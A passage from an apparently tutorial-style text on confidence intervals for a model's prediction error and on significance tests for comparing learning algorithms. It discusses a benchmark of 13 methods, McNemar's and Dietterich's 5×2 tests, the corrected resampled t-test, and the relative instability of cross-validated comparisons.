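Jiang and colleagues avoid the duplicate-record problem that probably spoiled the bootstrap in Roth's comparison. In each bootstrap sample, they leave out one patient at a time, along with all copies of that patient, fit the model to the remaining records, and average the losses on the patients left out. The interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of these averages over many bootstrap samples. With 100 bootstrap samples of 500 records, this takes more than 30,000 model fits.

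Noma and colleagues offer medical statisticians two further options. The location-shifted bootstrap computes each refitted model's error on the bootstrap sample used to fit it, takes the quantiles of these errors, and shifts them by an estimate of the optimism. The two-stage bootstrap repeats the entire error estimation, including its inner bootstrap, on every outer bootstrap sample.

Park and Lee found that Harrell's correction has a lasting bias for logistic regression with many features. This bias can also center the location-shifted interval on the wrong value. The interval narrows as the data grow but the bias remains, so its coverage can fall to zero.

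### A benchmark of 13 methods

Most of these intervals have no proof of coverage for the error that users care about, so their coverage has to be checked largely by experiment. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 methods in what they describe as the largest study on the subject. They included the methods above, a variant of Austern and Zhou's method that repeats the cross-validation, and an interval based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, a procedure Dietterich designed for comparing two models.

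Measuring coverage requires many independent data sets from the same source and the true error of each fitted model. The study used 19 data-generating processes, ten for classification and nine for regression. One was a very large physics data set. For seven others, the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on real tables and had it generate new rows. Three processes copied the correlations between features in medical data, and eight were artificial. For each process, the researchers usually drew 500 data sets at each sample size, from 100 to 10,000 records, and computed true errors on another 100,000 records. With 500 repetitions, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

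All 13 methods ran with four algorithms: linear or logistic regression, its ridge version, decision trees and random forests. The three best methods then also ran with boosted trees, a neural network and a lasso regression on data with up to 6,400 features. Although the methods that needed the most computation ran only on the smallest samples, the main experiments took more than 135 years of processor time.

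In the first round, the study rejected methods whose coverage was on average more than 10 points too low. It also rejected those whose intervals were typically wider than eight standard deviations of the estimate, about twice the ideal width. Five methods remained after further checks, none of them a bootstrap method:

- Hold-out with a 90/10 split had coverage about 4 points too low on average, but its intervals were much wider than those from repeated splits.

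- The interval of Bayle and colleagues was consistently narrow, with coverage that was generally good but somewhat too low. For decision trees, coverage fell as the number of folds increased.

- The corrected resampled-t interval had excellent average coverage with 90/10 splits. Fewer than 25 splits made it noticeably wider.

- Nested cross-validation was accurate and slightly too wide on samples of 100 and 500 records. With fewer than 25 repetitions, the width varied a lot from one data set to the next.

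- Conservative-Z was also accurate on small samples, with slightly more than the nominal coverage.

Pessimistic bias explains several of the failures. The interval of Bayle and colleagues kept its coverage of the K-fold test error at every sample size, but for models that kept improving with more data, its coverage of the final model's error fell as samples grew. In the earlier example with an error curve of $0.10 + 1/\sqrt n$, the bias of five-fold cross-validation reaches 0.4 standard errors at 10,000 records, which alone would lower coverage from 95% to about 93%. Coverage drops more for methods that train on less data. Dietterich's method trains on half the records, and its interval's coverage for random forests started at 90% and then fell sharply.

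Each method's intervals covered the conditional error and the expected error at very similar rates. An analyst who is unsure which error to target will therefore seldom need a different interval in practice, even though the two errors differ in theory.

The table shows how long each method took with a random forest, the slowest of the first four algorithms. The fits in the last two rows are for 100 records.

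| Method | Fits | 100 records | 500 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 1 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 2.5 s |
| Bayle and colleagues, 10 folds | 10 | 1.7 s | 2.0 s | 25 s |
| Corrected resampled-t, 25 splits | 25 | 4.1 s | 4.9 s | 60 s |
| Nested, 5 folds, 3 repetitions | 75 | 12 s | 14 s | 120 s |
| Conservative-Z, 10 divisions, 5 splits | 105 | 17 s | 18 s | 105 s |
| .632+ bootstrap, 100 samples | 101 | 19 s | 23 s | 252 s |
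| Nested, 5 folds, 200 repetitions | 5,000 | 810 s | 917 s | – |
| Austern and Zhou, 5 folds | 260 | 41 s | 219 s | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, 100 samples | about 6,400 | 1,157 s | – | – |

Nested cross-validation with only three repetitions was computationally feasible for large samples, but it did noticeably worse with tuned algorithms. For the neural network, almost every standard error was at one of the method's two limits, so the estimate itself was hardly used. More repetitions might have helped, but the corrected resampled-t interval already did better with a third of the fits.

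Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend the following:

- For up to about 100 records, use nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 repetitions, or conservative-Z with 25 divisions and at least ten splits per half.

- For more records, use the corrected resampled-t interval with at least 25 random 90/10 splits. Conservative-Z with ten divisions and five splits is an alternative with slightly better coverage and slightly wider intervals.

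With 1,000 patients, the hospital should therefore probably use the corrected resampled-t interval. This interval can also be used for the c-statistic, because it needs only one score per split, while nested cross-validation needs a separate loss for each record. For very large data sets, a simple hold-out interval becomes more attractive, because a large test set still leaves plenty of data for training.

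The recommendations come from averages over many problems, and even the best methods failed on some. The main results leave out three regression problems on which every method had poor coverage. Their outcomes had extreme outliers, or their features were so strongly correlated that linear models became unstable. When a few huge squared errors dominate the average error, a sample that contains none of them gives an interval that is too low and too narrow. Capping the largest errors helped considerably.

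The corrected resampled-t interval also had a weakness with decision trees, as its coverage on 10,000 records fell when the number of train-test splits increased. For unpruned trees, hundreds of splits do not necessarily make the interval safer than 25 do.

### Intervals from a single fit

Resampling intervals extrapolate from models trained on part of the data to the final model. Park and Lee avoid this for logistic regression by using only the final model. They use its predicted probabilities to estimate a single number measuring how far each patient's own outcome has pulled that patient's score. They then shift the scores back and use them to compute the Brier score or log loss.

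The adjusted losses are dependent because they all use the same fitted coefficients and correction. An interval that ignores this dependence is too narrow, so the method adds the uncertainty from both shared sources. The theory allows the number of features to grow in proportion to the number of patients. It assumes that the logistic model is correct and that the features are normally distributed, though it extends to some binary, categorical and skewed features.

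Clinical data often violate those assumptions. Park and Lee offer a version for ridge regression that covers the log loss even if the logistic model is wrong, provided the number of features grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$. In their simulations with normal features, most intervals had close to nominal coverage, as did the ridge intervals on repeated samples of clinical data. The method is a good choice for plain or ridge logistic regression, but it has no counterpart for random forests or boosted trees.

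### Uncertainty outside the intervals

The theory behind all these intervals treats the learning algorithm as a fixed function of the data. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues point out that no existing method explicitly models the randomness of fitting, such as initial weights or random choices during tuning. Refitting in every split adds some of this randomness to the scores, but the formulas don't account for it separately. In the benchmark, even the best methods tended to have worse coverage for algorithms with more randomness, often because a tuning search with a limited budget picked different configurations.

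The theory also usually treats the data split as fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation that comes from how the data are split. This matters most for a single hold-out, which doesn't average over several splits.

The interval accounts for tuning only if the team repeats the tuning in every split. The benchmark did this for boosted trees and the neural network, running a separate search on each training set. If the hospital first tunes on all its patients, by automated search or by hand, the interval will be centred on an optimistic estimate of the error.

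All the intervals also assume that future patients come from the same distribution as the data. Even if the hospital's interval runs from 17% to 23%, the model could misclassify 30% of patients at a second hospital with older patients or a different stress test. Resampling the first hospital's data would not reveal this.

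## Comparing two learning algorithms

Suppose the hospital team has a second learning algorithm and wants to know whether it predicts heart disease better than the first. The interval around each error rate is wide, but the team only needs the difference between the two rates, which is often much easier to estimate.

### Two models on the same patients

Models A and B make predictions for the same 200 test patients. Both are right on 150 patients, both are wrong on 30, only A is right on 14, and only B is right on 6. A's error rate is therefore 18% and B's is 22%, a difference of 4 percentage points.

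Let $d_i$ be B's loss on patient $i$ minus A's loss. It is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if the models agree. The difference in error rates is the average of these values, so its standard error is that of an ordinary average:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{14+6}{200} - 0.04^2\right)} \approx 0.022.$$

If the team ignored the pairing and added the two binomial variances, it would get 4.0 points instead of 2.2:

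$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82 + 0.22 \times 0.78}{200}} \approx 0.040.$$

The second formula leaves out the covariance. The variance of a difference is $(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\sigma_{AB})/n$, where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two models' losses on the same patient. A patient who is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and in this example subtracting $2\sigma_{AB}$ removes more than two thirds of the variance.

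The paired 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points, so even with pairing the team can't be sure that A is better. But pairing does reduce the number of patients needed to detect a one-point difference, from about 25,000 per model with separate test sets to about 7,800 shared patients if the models disagree on a tenth of them.

McNemar's test uses the same disagreements. If the models had equal error rates, the 20 disagreements would be like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is $(|14-6|-1)^2/(14+6) = 2.45$, which is below the 5% threshold of 3.84.

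Pairing can also make the standard error larger. Suppose only A is right on 54 patients, only B is right on 46, and both are right on the rest. The difference is again 4 points, but the paired standard error is 5.0 points and the unpaired one is 4.3. In simulations of such cases, Dietterich found that the unpaired test produced too many false positives. It worked acceptably with real algorithms, perhaps because most of them make their mistakes near the same class boundaries. The paired formula is correct in both cases and takes no extra work.

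### Two models or two algorithms

The paired standard error and McNemar's test compare two fitted models. Luo and Barber treat comparing two algorithms as a separate question. A researcher who has invented algorithm A needs to know whether it would still outperform algorithm B if both were trained on other data.

Suppose the true error of each algorithm's models varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, independently of the other algorithm's. The standard error of the 4-point gap, as an estimate of the difference between the algorithms, is then $\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2 \times 1.5^2} \approx 3.1$ points. The team can't measure this extra uncertainty from its test results because it ran each algorithm only once.

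With plenty of data, the team could split its records into several separate training sets and one test set, and train both algorithms on each training set. Dietterich describes an analysis of variance for this design that separates the effects of the algorithm, the training set and the test example. Most teams have too few records for this design, so they reuse records. Luo and Barber's limit on black-box tests also applies to comparisons, so a test on reused data has to rely on assumptions about the algorithms.

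### Ordinary t-tests on resampled scores

When Dietterich reviewed the available tests in 1998, the most popular one in machine learning was a t-test on random splits. The researcher trains both algorithms on each of $S$ splits, typically with two thirds of the records for training, and records the difference $d_j$ between their test errors. With $\bar d$ as the average difference and $s$ as the standard deviation of the differences, the statistic is

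$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt S}.$$

The formula treats the differences as independent, although the splits share most of their records. If the approximation behind the Nadeau and Bengio correction holds, ten random 90/10 splits would show a significant difference between two equally good algorithms about 15% of the time instead of 5%, and 100 splits would show one about 57% of the time. More splits shrink the formula's denominator, but they don't remove an advantage that one algorithm has by chance on these particular records.

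Dietterich demonstrated the problem using two artificial algorithms that had the same overall error rate but each performed better on a different half of the population. A random sample usually contains more records from one half, which favours the algorithm that performs better on that half. This chance imbalance produced significant t-test results, and it did so more often as the number of splits grew.

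A t-test on the ten differences from ten-fold cross-validation avoids overlapping test sets, but any two of its training sets still share 80% of the data. To measure how often this test finds a false difference between real algorithms, Dietterich compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour rule on three tasks. On each task, he weakened the better one until their average errors matched. The test found a false difference up to twice as often as the intended 5%. It was also the best at detecting real differences, so Dietterich considers it suitable when missing a real difference is the worse mistake.

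### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich traced the false differences to the average in the numerator. The folds are correlated, so an average over all of them can be far from the truth while the spread between them looks small. His own test uses only one difference in the numerator:

1. Divide the data randomly into two halves. Train both algorithms on the first half, test them on the second, and call the difference in error $p^{(1)}$. Swap the halves to get $p^{(2)}$.

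2. With $\bar p$ as the average of the two, compute $s^2 = (p^{(1)} - \bar p)^2 + (p^{(2)} - \bar p)^2$.

3. Do this for five random divisions, which gives $s_1^2$ to $s_5^2$.

4. Divide the first difference of the first division by the average variance:

$$t = \frac{p_1^{(1)}}{\sqrt{\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i^2}}.$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level if $t$ is above 2.57 or below −2.57, the limits for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. Splitting the data in half gives large test sets, and the two training sets in each division share no records. But the algorithms train on only half the data, and their ranking may be different when they train on all of it.

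The derivation still treats several dependent quantities as independent, so the case for the test is experimental.

| Test | Fits per algorithm | False differences in Dietterich's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar | 1 | never above 5% |
| t-test on random splits | one per split | far too many, rising with the number of splits |
| t-test on ten folds | 10 | up to twice the intended 5% |
| 5×2 test | 10 | acceptable on all three real tasks |

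The 5×2 test was slightly better than McNemar's at detecting real differences, but neither was good at it. On a letter-recognition task, the tests found a difference of at least ten percentage points only about a third of the time. Dietterich recommends the 5×2 test for algorithms that are practical to run ten times, and McNemar's for those that can run only once. He calls these conclusions tentative because they rest on two algorithms and three data sets.

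The single difference in the numerator creates a new problem, because the result can depend on which division comes first. Suppose that the five divisions give differences of (4, 1), (3, 0), (2, 3), (5, 1) and (1, 2) points. The denominator is 1.90 and $t = 4/1.90 = 2.11$, which is not significant. If the fourth division had come first, the same ten numbers would have given $t = 5/1.90 = 2.64$, which is significant.

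Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning*, noticed that the result can depend on factors that should not affect it, and proposed a statistic that combines all ten differences:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(p_i^{(j)}\big)^2}{2\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i^2}.$$

In the example, the combined statistic is $70/36 = 1.94$ in any order, well below the 5% threshold of 4.74. In Alpaydin's simulations, the combined test found fewer false differences and more real ones than the original test.

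### Replicability and the corrected t-test

Two teams may use the same test on the same data and reach opposite conclusions because they split the records differently, even if the test has the right error rate. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, argue that a good test should avoid this, and say that a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the random partition. If a test finds a difference on a share $r$ of all partitions, two teams will agree with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, which is only one half when $r$ is one half.

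Bouckaert and Frank compared several popular tests on standard algorithms and benchmark data. According to Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), they found the 5×2 test unsatisfactory and preferred the corrected resampled t-test. Bouckaert separately advised against sign tests, which only count how often each algorithm wins, because of their low replicability.

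The corrected test uses the same differences as the ordinary t-test on random splits, but divides their average by Nadeau and Bengio's corrected standard error. Suppose 25 random 90/10 splits give an average difference of 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 3 points. The ordinary statistic is 2.5, above the threshold of 2.06, but the corrected statistic is 1.3, below it. A second team using different splits of the same data would get a similar average, because averaging over many splits removes most of the split noise.

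A highly replicable test can still be invalid. With thousands of splits, teams using the ordinary t-test would all reach the same conclusion, but they could all be wrong that the algorithms differ.

### The probability of winning a single run

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore base their criterion on $P(A > B)$, the probability that algorithm A scores better than B in one run, where each run has a new data split and new random seeds. The researcher runs both algorithms several times in pairs, with the same split and seeds within each pair. The share of pairs in which A scores better estimates $P(A > B)$, and resampling the pairs with replacement gives a confidence interval. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

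The second condition is fairly lenient. If A wins 35 of 50 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.83, so A passes even though the estimate is only 0.70.

Bouthillier and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 for the probability that one algorithm outscores the other because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks. If the scores of both algorithms are normally distributed and independent with the same standard deviation, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.95 standard deviations. Their sample-size formula gives 29 pairs of runs for a 95% chance of detecting a true probability of 0.75, and about 180 pairs for 0.6.

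To measure error rates, they simulated scores with the variances they had observed on the five tasks. They compared their criterion with two common rules, under which A counts as better if it leads by a fixed margin. The margin was the average size of published improvements, about two standard deviations of a single run.

| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements | Detected improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
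| One run each, fixed margin | about 10% | about 75% | about 25% |
| Average of 50 runs, fixed margin | below 5% | about 90% | about 10% |
| Probability of winning, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% | about 70% |

An improvement here means a true probability of at least 0.75. Tuning each algorithm only once and reusing the configuration in all runs made the criterion somewhat less reliable, but it still did much better than the fixed margins.

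The last two rows differ mainly because the margin is about twice the advantage that counts as an improvement. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a t-test would set the margin from the variance and the number of runs. The table therefore doesn't show that their criterion is better than a t-test.

The threshold of 0.75 also does not correspond to a fixed difference in accuracy. Suppose A's true advantage is one point and the paired difference in a single run has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, all of it from evaluation noise. The probability that A wins is then about 0.67. With four times as many test records, it would be 0.82 for the same two algorithms.

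The 5% false-positive rate comes from simulated runs that shared at most their configuration. Real runs on random splits of one data set also share records, and resampling the pairs doesn't account for this. With enough runs, the interval, like that of the ordinary t-test, can become very narrow around an advantage that exists only in those records.

When many algorithms compete, the threshold also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Even then, the choice of winner may be partly arbitrary. Eve and colleagues mention a public challenge on detecting cancer in tissue scans, where the top algorithms were statistically indistinguishable.

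### Relative stability

The central limit theorem for cross-validation from 2020 gives valid intervals for the K-fold test error of a stable algorithm. It can also apply to the difference in test error between two algorithms. However, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) proved in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that two stable algorithms do not always make a stable comparison.

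Let $h(z, D)$ be the difference between the two algorithms' losses on a new record $z$ after both have trained on the same $n$ records $D$. The definition of relative stability uses two quantities:

- $\sigma_n^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h(Z, D) \mid Z]\big)$ is the variance of the loss difference between test records, after averaging over training sets.

- $\Delta_n$ is the measure of instability from the 2020 theorem (the expected squared effect of replacing one training record), applied to $h$ instead of a single loss.

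The comparison is relatively stable if

$$r_n = \frac{n\,\Delta_n}{\sigma_n^2} \to 0.$$

For a single algorithm, $h$ is its loss. Outcomes are noisy, so $\sigma_n^2$ normally converges to a positive constant, and relative stability then only requires that $n\,\Delta_n$ goes to zero. But if two algorithms converge to the same predictions, the difference between their losses goes to zero on every record, and so does $\sigma_n^2$. The comparison is then relatively stable only if $n\,\Delta_n$ goes to zero faster than $\sigma_n^2$.

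### Soft-thresholding and the Lasso

The proof uses an easy learning problem, a linear model with independent, normally distributed features and noise of variance $\tau^2$. At least one feature is useless, meaning its true coefficient is zero. Soft-thresholding starts from the least-squares coefficients, moves each one towards zero by $\lambda/n$, and sets it to zero if it would cross zero. The two algorithms are soft-thresholding with penalties $\lambda$ and $\lambda + 1$. In the theorem, $\lambda$ grows with $n$ but no faster than $\sqrt n$. The steps below use $\lambda = \sqrt n$.

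1. If a feature has a real effect, both algorithms keep it in large samples, and the second shrinks its coefficient by $1/n$ more than the first. The predictions, and therefore the losses, differ by an amount of order $1/n$, so $\sigma_n^2$ is of order $1/n^2$. More precisely, $n^2\sigma_n^2$ approaches $4\tau^2 q$, where $q$ is the number of features with a real effect.

2. The least-squares coefficient of a useless feature varies around zero by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same order as the threshold $\lambda/n$. If the coefficient is above the threshold, the two models differ by $1/n$ in this coefficient. If it is below, both set it to zero.

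3. Replacing one training record moves the coefficient by an amount of order $1/n$. This takes it across the threshold only if it was already that close, which has a probability of order $1/\sqrt n$. The loss difference then changes by an amount of order $1/n$, or $1/n^2$ when squared. $\Delta_n$ is therefore at least of order $n^{-5/2}$.

Putting these together, $r_n$ is at least of order

$$\frac{n \cdot n^{-5/2}}{n^{-2}} = \sqrt n.$$

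The ratio grows with the sample size. For soft-thresholding alone, by contrast, $\Delta_n$ is of order $1/n^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ approaches $2\tau^4$, so $r_n$ shrinks like $1/n$.

The Lasso, which fits the coefficients and the penalty together, gives nearly the same model when the features are uncorrelated. Bayle and colleagues extend the theorem to the Lasso by bounding the distance between the two methods. As printed, that step seems to work only if the penalty grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$. With $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt n$, the bound is of order $1/n$, which is larger than the fluctuations of order $n^{-5/4}$ that the extension has to preserve. For Lasso penalties of that size, simulations provide the stronger evidence.

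### Intervals that are too narrow

The simulations used ten features, four of them with a real effect, and noise with a standard deviation of 10. Bayle and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation 50,000 times at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 100,000 records, using Lasso penalties of $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt n + 1$. Intervals for a single Lasso had accurate coverage, but at the largest sample size, intervals for the difference between the two Lassos covered the true difference far less often than they should have. The result was similar when an inner cross-validation chose the penalty.

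Part of the shortfall is easy to calculate for soft-thresholding. The threshold is $1/\sqrt n$ and the coefficient of a useless feature has a standard deviation of about $10/\sqrt n$, so the coefficient is nonzero in about 92% of fits. A typical pair of models therefore differs in about $4 + 6 \times 0.92 \approx 9.5$ coefficients, but $\sigma_n^2$ reflects only the four with a real effect. This makes the variance of the loss differences for one pair of models about 2.4 times $\sigma_n^2$, which alone would lower the coverage of a 95% interval based on $\sigma_n^2$ to about 80%.

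In practice, an analyst has to estimate the variance from the losses within each fold. This estimate accounts for the effect of the useless features but not for the dependence between folds. In the simulations, it was larger than $\sigma_n^2$ but smaller than the true variance.

Some comparisons are relatively stable. In further simulations, two ridge regressions with slightly different penalties had a $\Delta_n$ of order $1/n^4$, far smaller than the condition requires. Two versions of soft-thresholding did too when all ten features had a real effect. Bayle and colleagues leave open whether relative instability always makes the intervals invalid.

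### Pairing and instability together

The paired standard error for the 200 patients does not depend on stability, because both models were fixed before the test. Stability matters when a team pools the differences from several pairs of models, as in cross-validation. Pairing removes the noise that comes from some records being easy or hard for both algorithms, which is nearly all the noise when the algorithms are similar. The effect of individual training records is negligible in a single algorithm's score, but it can be a large part of the noise that remains after pairing.

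The corrected t-test may have the same weakness. Its approximation assumes that the losses don't depend on the training set, which is less plausible for a small difference than for a single score.

A team can check several things before it trusts an interval for a difference:

- Is the difference large enough to matter? With 1,000 records, the squared errors of the two models in the simulation typically differ by about 0.07 per record, while the average squared error is about 100. No one should choose an algorithm on that basis, whatever the p-value.

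- Does the difference persist with new folds and seeds? If it changes by about as much as its standard error, the choice of training records matters a great deal. A steady difference is weaker evidence, because all the runs share the same data.

- How large is $r_n$? The team can replace one training record with a spare one, refit both algorithms, and measure how much each loss difference on a separate test set changes relative to the average change. The mean square of these values over many replacements estimates $\Delta_n$. Multiplying by $n$ and dividing by the variance of the loss differences gives a rough value of $r_n$, which should be well below 1 and smaller for the full training set than for half of it.

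If the comparison looks unstable, Bayle and colleagues offer a cautious alternative, which is to compute a separate 97.5% interval for each algorithm's K-fold test error, $[L_A, U_A]$ and $[L_B, U_B]$, and report $[L_B - U_A,\; U_B - L_A]$ for B's error minus A's. If the separate intervals are valid, each misses at most 2.5% of the time in large samples, so the reported interval covers the difference at least 95% of the time.

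The cautious interval loses the whole advantage of pairing. If cross-validation on 1,000 patients gave error rates of 18% and 22%, with the same rate of disagreement as before, the paired interval for the difference would run from 2.1 to 5.9 points, and the cautious interval from −1.7 to 9.7. In the soft-thresholding simulation, the cautious interval was several orders of magnitude wider than the usual one.

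### Comparisons across data sets

When researchers test whether one algorithm is better than another in general, their sample consists of data sets instead of individual records, and the level of noise differs between data sets. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks and Friedman tests for this purpose, but Bouthillier and colleagues point out that these tests have very little power with the three to five data sets used in a typical machine-learning paper.
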